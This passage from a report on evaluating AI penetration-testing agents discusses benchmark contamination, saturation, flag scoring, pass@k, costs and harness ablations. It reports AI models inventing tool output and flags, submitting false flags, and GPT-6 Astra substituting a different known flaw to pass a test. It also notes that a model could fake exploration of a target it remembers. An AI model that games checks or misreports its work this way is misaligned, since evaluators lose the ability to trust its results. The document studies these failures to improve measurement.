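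Stage scores can also mislead readers who treat them as forecasts. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. When the researchers supplied accurate details of the vulnerability, success rates were as high as 90.0%. When the agents had to explore on their own, they found only about half of the vulnerabilities. If failures at the two stages were independent, an agent that matched both figures would complete about 45% of the attacks. The result could be lower still on a real network, because mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. A stage benchmark removes those mistakes by supplying a correct starting point.

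### How test tasks get into training data

Developers train language models on text from all over the web, where players publish write-ups of CTF tasks after contests and researchers post their benchmarks in public repositories. If a model is trained after this material appears, its training data may include the answers. The presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data is called contamination. It inflates the model's score by an amount that cannot be determined from the score alone.

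In security, it is not always clear what prior knowledge should count as contamination. It is fair for a model to recognise an old flaw in a web server, since a good human tester knows the famous vulnerabilities too. It is a problem if the model remembers the particular task, such as which page has the flaw or what the flag is, because that knowledge will be useless on a customer's system.

The EnIGMA paper reports direct signs of such memory in cases where the system's model invented tool output, a failure it calls "soliloquizing". A single reply may contain a series of thoughts, actions and invented "observations", and sometimes ends in a flag. Peng and colleagues report that this occurred mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On InterCode-CTF, soliloquizing affected 38.4% of that model's trajectories, and the rate of solution leakage, where the answer apparently came from training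 data, was 14.1%.

The 38.4% is not a contamination rate, because much of what a model invents in this way is wrong, and Peng and colleagues regard soliloquizing mainly as a breakdown that happens when a task is too hard. The 14.1% is better evidence of contamination, since a model can hardly produce the correct flag for a machine it has not contacted unless it has seen the flag before or the flag is easy to guess. This figure may still be too low, because a model that remembers the solution but runs every tool in the proper order leaves a log that looks like competent work.

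InterCode-CTF's tasks are relatively old, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a reason for the leakage. It is unknown how far the result applies to newer tasks and models.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to use tasks that are newer than the model. Cybench's tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In the GPT-4 experiment, eleven of the fifteen vulnerabilities (73%) became public after the model's training data ended. This protection expires as newer models are trained, so a benchmark that was clean for GPT-4 may be thoroughly contaminated for its successors. By the end of 2026, a task from 2024 is old enough to be in the training data of any leading model.

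Testing on recent vulnerabilities also doesn't rule out help from the agent's tools. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 3 Pro, whose training data ended in January 2025, exploited a vulnerability disclosed that April. It had no web access, but one of its tools included a ready-made attack for that vulnerability. The researchers correctly treat the vulnerability as unknown to the model. The result is useful evidence of what agents can do with a well-stocked toolkit, but it doesn't show that the model could have worked out the attack by itself.

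Another defence is to write original tasks and keep them private. In August 2024, XBOW stated that the solutions to its 104 tasks were "guaranteed not to be in the training set of any AI model". Three months later, XBOW (2024) published the tasks for others to use, so the guarantee no longer covered models trained afterwards. Keeping the tasks private would have preserved the guarantee, but outsiders could not have checked the tasks or repeated the results.

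XBOW included a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a file as test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on marked files. XBOW also asked developers directly: "don't include them in your training data". The canary depends on developers' cooperation, and it doesn't catch a blog post that describes a task without copying the string. Peng and colleagues chose the XBOW tasks partly for this protection, and claim only that it makes contamination somewhat less likely.

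Researchers can also disguise the target. CheckMate's developers removed identifying names from all 120 of their containers so that the model could not recognise a practice target by its label. Renaming does not remove a model's memory of how the attack works, and an agent may still recognise the program from its behaviour. The developers also avoided Hack The Box because many write-ups of its machines are public.

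Changing the flag is an easy extra precaution. Peng and colleagues set their own flags, so a model would not have earned credit by reciting a published one, but a model that remembered the route could still follow it to the new flag.

The remaining option is to check after the run for signs that the model had memorized the target. Researchers working with GOAD examined the command logs for steps that did not follow from anything the agent had found, such as going straight to an account that no earlier output had mentioned. This can catch a model that skips the exploration, but not one that explores first and then "discovers" what it already knew. Reviewing the logs by hand is also slow. Peng and colleagues had more than 15 people review some 1,500 logs over four months.

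### When a test stops discriminating

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it. It can still show that a new system has reached a certain level, but it can no longer rank the best ones. The XBOW benchmark is close to saturation. Redpick reports solving all 104 tasks, and the testing company Cobalt reports solving 103. Cobalt says in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* that its score "doesn't actually matter", because the tasks cover only a narrow part of what a tester looks for in a web application.

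CVE-Bench went from hard to saturated in little more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company had retired CVE-Bench and an internal set of CTF tasks because its models had saturated both.

One of the replacements was ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it, so it only has to build the attack, not explore a network or find the vulnerability. A program checks for 16 achievements in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

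OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the result. In one run, GPT-6 Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that to reach the top tier. This would be useful to a real attacker, but the test was meant to measure whether the model could exploit the given flaw. ExploitGym, a separate benchmark with 869 challenges, guards against such substitutions by having a second AI system check that the agent used the intended vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% there and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, so ExploitGym still shows a difference between the two models.

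OpenAI responded by building a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version (launch announcement, table).

Memory may not explain the whole drop of 61 points, because several other things changed at the same time. The new flaws affect more recent versions of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, in which case 100% would be impossible. The scoring probably differs too. The original version combines five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any one of them runs the attacker's code. On the new version, 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number, so the figure must either average repeated attempts or include partial credit. The scoring rule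 affects the result, and Epoch AI, a research group that also charts ExploitBench results, uses the average over attempts. To measure the effect of memory, OpenAI would have to score both versions by the same rule and show that the two sets of flaws are equally hard.

The new version separates the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5% on it. OpenAI attributes the low score partly to a 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits, but even that score leaves a wide gap.

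A benchmark can become too easy even when its tasks are new to the models. SRE-Bench, which measures how well a model can work out what a compiled program does, uses 262 compiled files made from 19 privately written programs, so no model should have seen them. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Contamination should not explain these scores, but they leave so little room for improvement that the benchmark will need harder tasks. Results on the new tasks won't be comparable with older results unless someone runs the older models again. OpenAI could do that with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a university group that relied on a commercial model may find that the company has since withdrawn it.

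## How a run is turned into a score

When a run ends, the evaluator has a trajectory log, the target's final state, and perhaps a flag or a written report. To turn these into a score, the evaluator must decide what counts as success, whether an unfinished attack earns partial credit, how to combine repeated runs, and how to treat mistakes and expense. Some of these choices change the score by ten percentage points or more for the same system behavior.

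### Capturing the flag

Most published scores depend on flags. *Baselines Before Architecture* planted a fresh random flag before every run, stored its hash (a fingerprint computed from the text), and counted a task as solved if the transcript contained a string with the same hash. Peng and colleagues required the agent to find and submit the right flag. An agent that displayed the real flag but submitted something else would apparently pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

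When a run is scored by its flag, a nearly correct flag earns no credit. On one cryptography task in *AutoPenBench*, the agent recovered the secret key but left off the last two characters of the flag, so it scored zero, the same as an agent that never found the machine.

Scoring by flag also rewards only one goal. Ethiack, a company that sells an autonomous testing agent, had security researchers list every weakness they could find in one of the XBOW tasks, and they found 20 (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026, *From Controlled to the Wild*). An agent that took the flag but missed most of these weaknesses would still get full marks, even though a client would want them reported.

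Some evaluators weight the flags by difficulty. Peng and colleagues gave two points for an easy task, three for a medium one and five for a hard one. With two runs on each of 22 tasks, the maximum score was 130. LuaN1aoAgent and XBow-Competition both succeeded in 30 of 44 runs, but LuaN1aoAgent scored 83 and XBow-Competition 77, because more of LuaN1aoAgent's successes came on harder tasks. SickHackShark also scored 77, with 29 successes. The weights are sensible but arbitrary, and the points don't directly show how often a system succeeds.

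### False flags

Peng and colleagues found false flags in eight systems, but their detailed breakdown names only six. It lists 28 combinations of system and task with false flags, about a tenth of all the combinations tested. CHYing accounts for nine of the 28 and H-Pentest for six. The two systems missing from the breakdown may be CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, which submitted false flags after the switch to stronger backbone models.

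Most of the errors were misreadings. One task's home page contained an encoded string that decoded to a joke about "script kiddies", slang for unskilled attackers. The joke was in curly brackets, as flags usually are, and several systems submitted it. On another task, which required combining two weaknesses, SickHackShark had worked out the attack and uploaded its own test text, formatted like a flag. When the page displayed that text, the system mistook it for the real flag and stopped.

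In other cases the harness was at fault. Sub-agent-autopt's harness searched the model's output for anything that looked like a flag. When the model wrote a placeholder, the word "flag" followed by dots in brackets, the harness ended the run and scored it as a success, even though the model had not offered it as its answer. Better software can prevent this kind of error, but Peng and colleagues think misreadings are hard to eliminate.

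Relying on an agent's own claims of success can inflate its score. CHYing captured the real flag in 17 of 44 runs (39%) but also submitted false flags on nine tasks, so counting every claimed success would raise its total to at least 26 (59%). An agent that misreads the evidence during a run is unlikely to notice the error afterwards. A separate program that compares the submission with the planted flag, or inspects the target directly, does not depend on the agent's interpretation.

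Evaluators should also state what happens after a wrong submission. An agent that submits a false flag loses a few steps if the checker rejects the flag and lets it continue, but fails the whole task if the run ends there. Ending the run is closer to commercial use, where there is no planted flag and no checker to reject a wrong answer so that the agent can keep working.

### Partial credit for milestones

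A milestone is an intermediate step that earns partial credit. AutoPenBench defines milestones for each task. One of the easiest tasks has eight: find the machine, identify its login service, obtain a password, log in, notice that the account has excessive rights, become administrator, read the flag, and submit it. The progress rate is the number of milestones reached divided by the total. An agent that logs in and then gets stuck has a progress rate of 4/8, or 0.5.

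The judge, GPT-4o, receives the log and one milestone at a time, and identifies the step, if any, at which the agent reached that milestone. A person can then correct the result. This correction is more important because the agent in the main experiment also ran on GPT-4o, so the judge may have made some of the same mistakes.

The autonomous agent failed 26 of the 33 tasks, with an average progress rate of 0.39 on those failures. The progress rate distinguishes between failures that the success rate counts the same. The agent solved none of the four cryptography tasks but reached 55% of their milestones on average. It reached only 8% on the network-security tasks it failed.

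Partial credit can still overstate an agent's ability. On all five access-control tasks, the agent reached at least 40% of the milestones by guessing a password and getting into the machine. Each milestone counts the same, whether it takes one routine scan or an hour of careful work, so the score depends partly on how many milestones the developers assigned to the easy steps.

Averaging progress over only the failed tasks can also make a better agent look worse. With human assistance, the agent solved four of the five access-control tasks instead of one, but its average progress rate on failures fell from 0.49 to 0.44 because that average now covered only the one remaining failure. If each solved task counts as 1, the average over all five tasks rises from 0.59 to 0.89, which reflects the improvement much better.

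CheckMate's developers used the same eleven milestones for every target, which makes different targets easier to compare. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) reports that they compared each run with the known solution by hand. The milestones include obtaining a method of attack and, later, running commands of the attacker's choice on the target. The developers also allow for parallel paths, since an agent may come across a password at any point.

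Parallel paths are a problem for any fixed sequence of milestones. Happe and Cito object that milestones tend to assume linear progress, while real attackers go back, branch off and combine findings. They also warn against defining a milestone by the tool the agent must use, because an agent that chooses a newer tool may get no credit for the same result. They recommend defining each milestone by its result and checking it automatically. In one Cybench mode, the agent answers a series of questions about intermediate results, such as which files contain passwords. This makes progress easy to check, but the questions also guide the agent, so the score no longer measures unaided work.

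AutoPenBench recorded the agent detecting the weakness in three of ten runs on the same task, but exploiting it in four. The agent is unlikely to have exploited a weakness it had not found, so either the marking missed a detection or the agent reached the exploitation milestone by a route that the list of milestones did not cover.

### Why stage scores overstate whole attacks

Suppose an attack has seven stages and an agent gets through each of them 85% of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 0.85⁷, or about 32%. To complete 85% of attacks, the agent would need to get through each stage almost 98% of the time.

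This is only an illustration, because real stages are not independent. A well-documented target may be easy at every stage, so successes cluster on the same targets and the overall rate is higher than 32%. If all we know is that each of the seven stages has a success rate of 85%, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to 85%.

The multiplication is exact if each rate counts only the attempts that got through all the earlier stages. In AutoPenBench's 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, for example, the agent found the target machine in all 11 and identified the vulnerable application in six. It chose the right attack in five of those six, configured it correctly in three of those five, and captured the flag in one of those three. The five stage rates are 100%, 55%, 83%, 60% and 33%. Their average is 66%, but their product is 9%, which is the share of tasks the agent solved.

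Stage benchmarks give the agent a correct starting point even on targets where it would never have got that far, so they do not measure these rates. Multiplying their scores therefore only roughly estimates the result of a whole attack.

### Combining repeated runs

Since results vary from run to run, many evaluators report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a way to estimate it from a larger number of runs. They were testing computer programs written by an OpenAI model called Codex, which is different from the present-day coding agent of that name. For each task, the estimate is:

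pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of runs carried out, c is the number that succeeded, and k is the number of attempts allowed, which cannot exceed n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The denominator is the number of possible groups of k runs, and the numerator is the number of those groups in which every run failed. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of groups with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this share over all tasks.

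For the AutoPenBench target that the agent exploited in four of ten runs, pass@1 is 40%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 20 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. Pass@5 is 98%. The shorter formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k tends to give too low a figure, and here it gives 78% for pass@3.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator needs independent attempts, and the number of attempts, n, must be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem, with k up to 100. Penetration-testing studies can rarely run that many, and some systems keep memories between runs, so their attempts are not independent.

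*Baselines Before Architecture* ran each condition twice on the 104 XBOW tasks. Codex, running on GPT-5, solved 70 tasks in each pass and 81 in at least one. The two passes total 140 successes, so Codex solved 59 tasks (140 − 81) in both passes, 22 in only one, and 23 in neither. The table shows the credit each group of tasks earns under three scoring rules.

| Result over two passes | Tasks | Both passes required | Average of the passes | Either pass accepted |
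|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved twice | 59 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solved once | 22 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Never solved | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total credit | 104 | 59 | 70 | 81 |
| Score | | 57% | 67% | 78% |

The middle score is pass@1 and the last is pass@2. With n = 2 and c = 1, the formula gives 1 − C(1, 1)/C(2, 1) = ½ for one attempt and 1 − C(1, 2)/C(2, 2) = 1 for two, which are the values in the second row. More than a fifth of the tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the other way round, so the two identical totals of 70 are not evidence of a very steady system.

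All three figures are valid, but they suit different needs. The 67% figure is relevant to a client who pays for one test, and 57% to a client who needs the same weakness to turn up at every retest. The 78% figure suits someone who can make two attempts and recognise the successful one. As with CTFSOLVER's parallel solvers, comparing it with another system's single run is fair only if the total budgets match. Using this kind of comparison, the researchers found that repeated runs of a plain agent could match some specialised systems, but this result also depends on how much of the score comes from the harness.

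Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an all-knowing judge pick the best of k attempts. One version of their model solved 77.5% of problems when any of 100 attempts could count, but 44.5% when they had to choose one without running the tests and took the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability. The flag identifies the successful run in a CTF task, but on a customer's network somebody has to read the reports from all k runs and work out which findings are real.

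### Time, tokens and money

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the runs cost. In the same experiment, Codex with GPT-5 cost an average of $27.71 per pass, or $0.27 per task. A successful run cost $0.15 on average and a failed one $0.51, because an agent that is making no progress tends to continue until it gives up or reaches its limit. About a third of the runs failed, and they accounted for about three-fifths of the spending. With GPT-5.5 the difference was larger, at $0.44 for a successful run and $3.47 for a failed one.

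The cost of a solved task can be calculated from these figures in several ways. The successful run itself cost $0.15, but dividing the total cost by the 70 solved tasks gives $0.40, which is closer to what a customer would pay. PentestGPT V2's developers report a median of $0.18 per task, but a median barely reflects the most expensive runs, so it is not comparable with either figure.

Peng and colleagues calculated time and tokens only over successful runs, which can favour systems that solve only the easier tasks. On medium tasks, Cruiser's successful runs took an average of 295 seconds and CTFSOLVER's took 612, but Cruiser succeeded in 8 of 18 runs and CTFSOLVER in 14. CTFSOLVER's average probably includes difficult tasks that Cruiser never finished. To compare their speed, an evaluator would have to use only the tasks that both solved, or include the time spent on failures.

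The time a run takes also depends on details that have little to do with skill. VulnBot opens a remote connection for each command and waits up to 120 seconds if a tool stops to ask a question. A limit on steps can hide such delays. AutoPenBench's agent chose a scanning method that took about an hour on simple network tasks, but still received full credit because the benchmark counted steps rather than time.

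Tokens measure the amount of text the model processes. Each call uses more tokens as the history grows. Peng and colleagues give an example in which two consecutive calls use 21,000 tokens early in a run and 81,000 later, so counting calls would miss most of the growth. Tokens do not translate directly into money, because prices differ between models. In one of their comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 used about a third as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.2 but cost more overall, because its price was nearly 20 times as high for input and nearly 60 times as high for output.

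Even with one model, cost depends on the kind of token. In the Codex experiment, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 per million for input the provider had stored from an earlier call, and $10 per million for output. Codex used 183.7 million tokens over two passes. At the new-input price, these would have cost about $230, but the actual bill was about $55, so most of them must have been stored input.

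Half of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed recorded token counts and used them to estimate costs. Happe and Cito recommend stating the cost in money because prices change so often. Publishing the token counts by type as well is safer, since others can then apply new prices. *Baselines Before Architecture* had to recalculate its GPT-5.2 costs this way because its software had used a provisional price during the runs. This corrected the reported costs, but the provisional price had already affected when runs stopped.

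### Scoring written findings

A commercial client receives a list of weaknesses, so the most relevant score would measure how complete and accurate that list is. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (Conde et al., May 2026) presents a protocol for this. Ethiack developed it because, according to the paper, improvements on controlled benchmarks often failed to appear when the company's agent worked for real clients. That agent competes with some of the systems Ethiack evaluates, which is a reason to look closely at the protocol's rules.

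The protocol starts with a ground truth, a list of the weaknesses experts know the target contains. Conde and colleagues used three deliberately vulnerable web applications, whose lists had 60, 28 and 20 entries, 108 in total. An entry must be specific enough to distinguish one weakness from another of the same type, but must not prescribe how the agent should find or describe it. Each agent received the application's address and an instruction to find and exploit everything it could.

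A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, then checks whether each finding describes the same weakness as each entry. A vague finding may match several entries, and several findings may match the same entry, so a standard matching algorithm then forms as many pairs as possible while using each finding and each entry at most once.

Suppose a target has four known weaknesses, listed as entries 1 to 4, and an agent reports four findings. Finding A could match entry 1 or entry 2, findings B and C both match only entry 1, and finding D matches nothing. The algorithm assigns A to entry 2 and either B or C to entry 1. The result is two true positives, one duplicate (the unassigned finding of B and C), one false positive (D) and two false negatives (entries 3 and 4).

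Precision is the share of true positives among true and false positives, here 2/3. Recall is the share of known weaknesses that the agent found, here 2/4. The F1 score, which weights the two equally, is 0.57. The F0.5 score, a variant that gives more weight to precision, is 0.63. The protocol also awards points for severity, from 3 for a low-severity weakness to 50 for a critical one, so that an agent cannot make up for missing a critical weakness by listing a few low-severity ones.

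The matching rule is lenient in two ways. It counts a vague finding as a match whenever an unclaimed entry fits, as with finding A. It also leaves duplicates out of the precision score, so an agent could report one weakness ten times without lowering its precision, although the client would still have to read all ten reports. Conde and colleagues publish the number of duplicates separately.

Unmatched findings count as false positives at first, but some may be real weaknesses that the experts missed. Experts therefore review them periodically, add the real ones to the ground truth and rescore earlier runs. This is fairer than using a fixed list, but a system's precision and recall can change after publication, so each score needs to be reported with the version of the list used. An unusual agent may also score too low until the next review, because its correct findings are the least likely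 to be on the list.

The researchers tested the judge on 50 findings that experts had assessed, 25 true and 25 false. GPT-5.4 Mini made about one error on average, usually labelling a true finding a duplicate. That is a good result on a small and rather easy sample. The 25 true findings all matched different entries, so the test did not show how well the method handles real duplicates.

No system found all the known weaknesses in a single run. Claude Code had the highest F1 score. Its precision was about 81%, so nearly one in five of its findings was false, not counting duplicates. Strix, a specialised open-source system using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more precise but missed more weaknesses.

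Conde and colleagues also merged the findings from three runs of each system. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. PentAGI, another open-source system, accumulated so many false positives with the same model that its F0.5 score for the merged list was lower than its average for single runs. Extra runs can lower F0.5 because it penalizes false findings, whereas they can only raise pass@k or leave it unchanged.

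## How much comes from the harness and how much from the model

A success rate measures the combined performance of a harness and its backbone model, but readers tend to credit the model, while developers of new systems tend to credit the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores on long tasks cannot fairly rank models unless researchers disclose the harness, because the same model can rank above or below a competitor depending on the software around it. Disclosure helps others repeat a test, but researchers have to keep one part fixed and change the other to find out how much each contributes.

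### Thirteen harnesses on one model

Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source systems with two plain-agent baselines, running all of them on the same open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The baselines were the coding agents Kimi CLI and Claude Code, both given the same short instruction and general tools.

All 15 attempted the 22 XBOW tasks twice, for a total of 660 runs. Before each test cycle, the researchers cleared the agent's history and reset the targets. Each flag was worth two to five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130.

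| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| *Baseline: Kimi CLI* | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| *Baseline: Claude Code* | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
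| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Even on a single model, the totals run from 18 to 88, so the harness clearly matters. Most of its effect here is harmful, however. The best system finished 16 points ahead of the stronger baseline, while the worst finished 54 points behind it. Nine of the 13 scored lower than both baselines, so a developer who had taken Kimi CLI and added nothing would have beaten most of the field. (The paper's table of running times gives the Kimi baseline 16 easy and 13 medium successes, which would raise its total to 76. Its rank would stay the same.)

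Two of the systems run on the same coding agents as the baselines, so their scores show more closely what the developers' security work adds. XBow-Competition adds security-specific instructions and a knowledge base to Kimi CLI and scored 77, compared with 72 for Kimi CLI alone. Tinyctfer adds its own procedures and tools to Claude Code and scored 68, compared with 69 for Claude Code alone.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why the baselines are strong. Commercial coding agents already manage long histories well, and the plain versions let the model choose how to carry out each step. Many of the specialised systems restrict that choice, or lose information when they condense the history or pass work between agents.

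The systems in the experiment differed in more than their harnesses. Each kept its default limit on the number of rounds, and where it had none, the researchers set one based on successful runs of similar tasks. CTFSOLVER's parallel solvers may also account for part of its lead. PentestGPT's score is the least informative because the researchers had to replace its human operator with an automatic rule for choosing the next task, and that rule may have affected the score as much as the original design did.

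### What happens when a part is removed

The ranking cannot show which part of a harness helps. To find out, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six systems and reran the 22 tasks.

| System | With knowledge base | Without | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
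| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |

Four systems improved, although the paper's introduction gives the number as three. Most of the changes come from very few flags. LuaN1aoAgent's seven-point gain, for example, comes from one more easy success and one more hard success in 44 runs, which could be luck. XBow-Competition's six-point loss is just as small, but it puts the system one point below the plain Kimi baseline, so its earlier narrow lead may have depended on the knowledge base.

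Cruiser's improvement is harder to dismiss because it gained seven successes, six of them on easy tasks. A possible cause, based on the logs, is that its knowledge base included examples of common passwords and the agent tried only those at login pages. Without the examples, it found the right credentials through its own guesses. Several of its earlier failures had therefore happened at the login page, before it reached the weakness the task was meant to test.

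Agents rarely consulted their knowledge bases. LuaN1aoAgent did so in half of its 44 runs, and lookups made up at most 1.8% of its tool calls in any run. Cruiser consulted its knowledge base in nine runs. A knowledge base that an agent seldom uses can have little effect on the outcome, which is another reason to be cautious about the smaller changes in the table.

When agents did look something up, they often found material on the wrong weakness. On one task, both CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition retrieved advice about forging login tokens, which was the wrong attack for that task. Both eventually dropped the idea, but XBow-Competition pursued it for a considerable time first. On another task, XBow-Competition retrieved two relevant passages, tested the approach in one, and never returned to the other.

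The researchers also varied the number of tools. CyberStrikeAI scored 58 with its full set of 115 tools and 55 with a reduced set of 30. The reduced version's scores match those in the main comparison, so the 55 points in the ranking appear to belong to it rather than to the full system. With fewer security tools, the agent wrote more Python code. Python accounted for 11.2% of its calls on easy tasks and 29.3% on medium ones. This worked reasonably well on easy and medium tasks, but the reduced version solved no hard tasks, while the full version solved one in a single run.

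A large tool set also has drawbacks. On one medium task, the full version had a tool for the relevant class of vulnerability but never called it, and spent most of its rounds on general-purpose tools. It failed that task, which the reduced version solved at least once. Overall, the full version scored only three points higher because it gained nine points on easy and hard tasks but lost six on medium ones.

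### Changing the model under two harnesses

Peng and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They took CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, and ran each of them on five models.

| Backbone model | CTFSOLVER | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 99 | +7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 94 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 | 77 | +11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 91 | 68 | +23 |
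| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 55 | +19 |
| Average | 88.6 | 78.6 | +10 |

With these two harnesses, the choice of model affects the score more than the choice of harness. Averaged over both harnesses, the models range from 64.5 points for GPT-5.2 to 102.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 38, while the harnesses are ten points apart on average. Yet the 13 harnesses in the main comparison differed by 70 points on one model. Which matters more therefore depends on the harnesses and models researchers include. The model will matter most in a study of good harnesses and very unequal models, but the harness may matter more if some of the harnesses are badly built.

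The averages also don't show how much the effects of the harness and the model depend on each other. CTFSOLVER is the better harness for four of the models but the worse one for Gemini. DeepSeek's reasoning version scores higher than the standard version in CTFSOLVER but lower in XBow-Competition.

Some of these reversals have simple causes. CTFSOLVER allows each solver 30 rounds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to run out while it was on the right track. It scored nothing on the hard tasks in CTFSOLVER, but 15 points on them in XBow-Competition. XBow-Competition ends a run when the model replies without requesting a tool, which cut some of GPT-5.2's runs short because it sometimes stopped to summarise after about 20 of its 100 rounds. A person would probably have told it to carry on.

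Even the number of agents used can change with the model. On Claude Opus 4.6, XBow-Competition's main agent called the sub-agent it had ignored on DeepSeek, though only on a few of the more difficult tasks. On one hard task, the sub-agent found a solution with the help of a fresh context, free of the main agent's long record of failed attempts. An ablation of the sub-agent on DeepSeek would have found no effect, and the researchers might have concluded that the sub-agent was useless.

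### Combining weaknesses and exploiting known ones

Two of the 22 tasks show in more detail what a stronger model or a better harness can contribute. For each, Peng and colleagues read the logs of all 30 runs and recorded how far the agents got.

On the first of these tasks, the agent had to combine several weaknesses to reach the flag. In 10 runs (33%) it did not find all of them. In 11 (37%) it found them all but did not manage to combine them, and in 4 (13%) it tried to combine them but made a mistake. It succeeded in 5 runs (17%), each with a different system.

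Peng and colleagues conclude that explicit memory helps with such tasks. LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark, which record discoveries outside the ordinary history and feed them back to the model, succeeded in two of four runs between them. In the two failed runs, they also recorded that they needed to combine the weaknesses, but failed for other reasons. The logs make the explanation plausible, but the success rates do not support it, because the two plain baselines, which have no such security-specific memory, also succeeded in two of four runs. The only other success was CTFSOLVER's, which the researchers attribute to coincidence because one of its parallel solvers happened to pick up a clue left by another.

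A stronger model had a much clearer effect. XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI failed all six of their runs on DeepSeek. With Claude Opus 4.6 instead, all three completed the task consistently, although none has an effective explicit memory. The model could apparently keep track of the connection between the weaknesses by itself.

The other task involved a publicly known vulnerability, which agents had more trouble exploiting than identifying. They matched the target to the right CVE entry in 25 of the 30 runs but captured the flag in only eight. CTFSOLVER succeeded twice, and six other systems, including both baselines, succeeded once each.

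CTFSOLVER's perfect record came from its knowledge base, which contained a tested attack for that vulnerability. Without the knowledge base, it failed both times, and those two failures account for all four points it lost in the ablation. Stronger models could also solve the task fairly reliably, so the missing knowledge can come from either the model or the harness. Peng and colleagues prefer a regularly updated knowledge base. That is sensible advice for developers, but a success that depends on already having the right attack stored is weak evidence of how a system would handle a different vulnerability.

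### A plain agent against MAPTA and PentestGPT V2

The baselines in Peng and colleagues' experiment ran on a model well behind the best. In July 2026, *Baselines Before Architecture* tested plain agents on stronger models and compared them with two specialised systems, PentestGPT V2 and MAPTA, which divides the work among a coordinator, agents that carry out the attack, and a component that checks the result.

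To choose a baseline, researchers at the security company Kroda Labs first ran three plain coding agents on GPT-5, each for two passes over all 104 XBOW tasks. The agents' results differed a good deal. Codex solved 70 tasks in each pass, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46.

They also tried to improve Codex by adding security instructions. A detailed version reduced its results to 64 and 58 tasks, and another version, which replaced more of the standing instructions, produced 60 and 68. Both cost more than the original. Someone else might have written better instructions than these two versions, but a developer evidently cannot assume that security advice in the prompt improves a capable coding agent.

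The researchers then took the specialised systems' published scores and compared them with plain Codex on the closest available model.

| Model | Specialised system | Plain Codex, average of two passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA, 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points |

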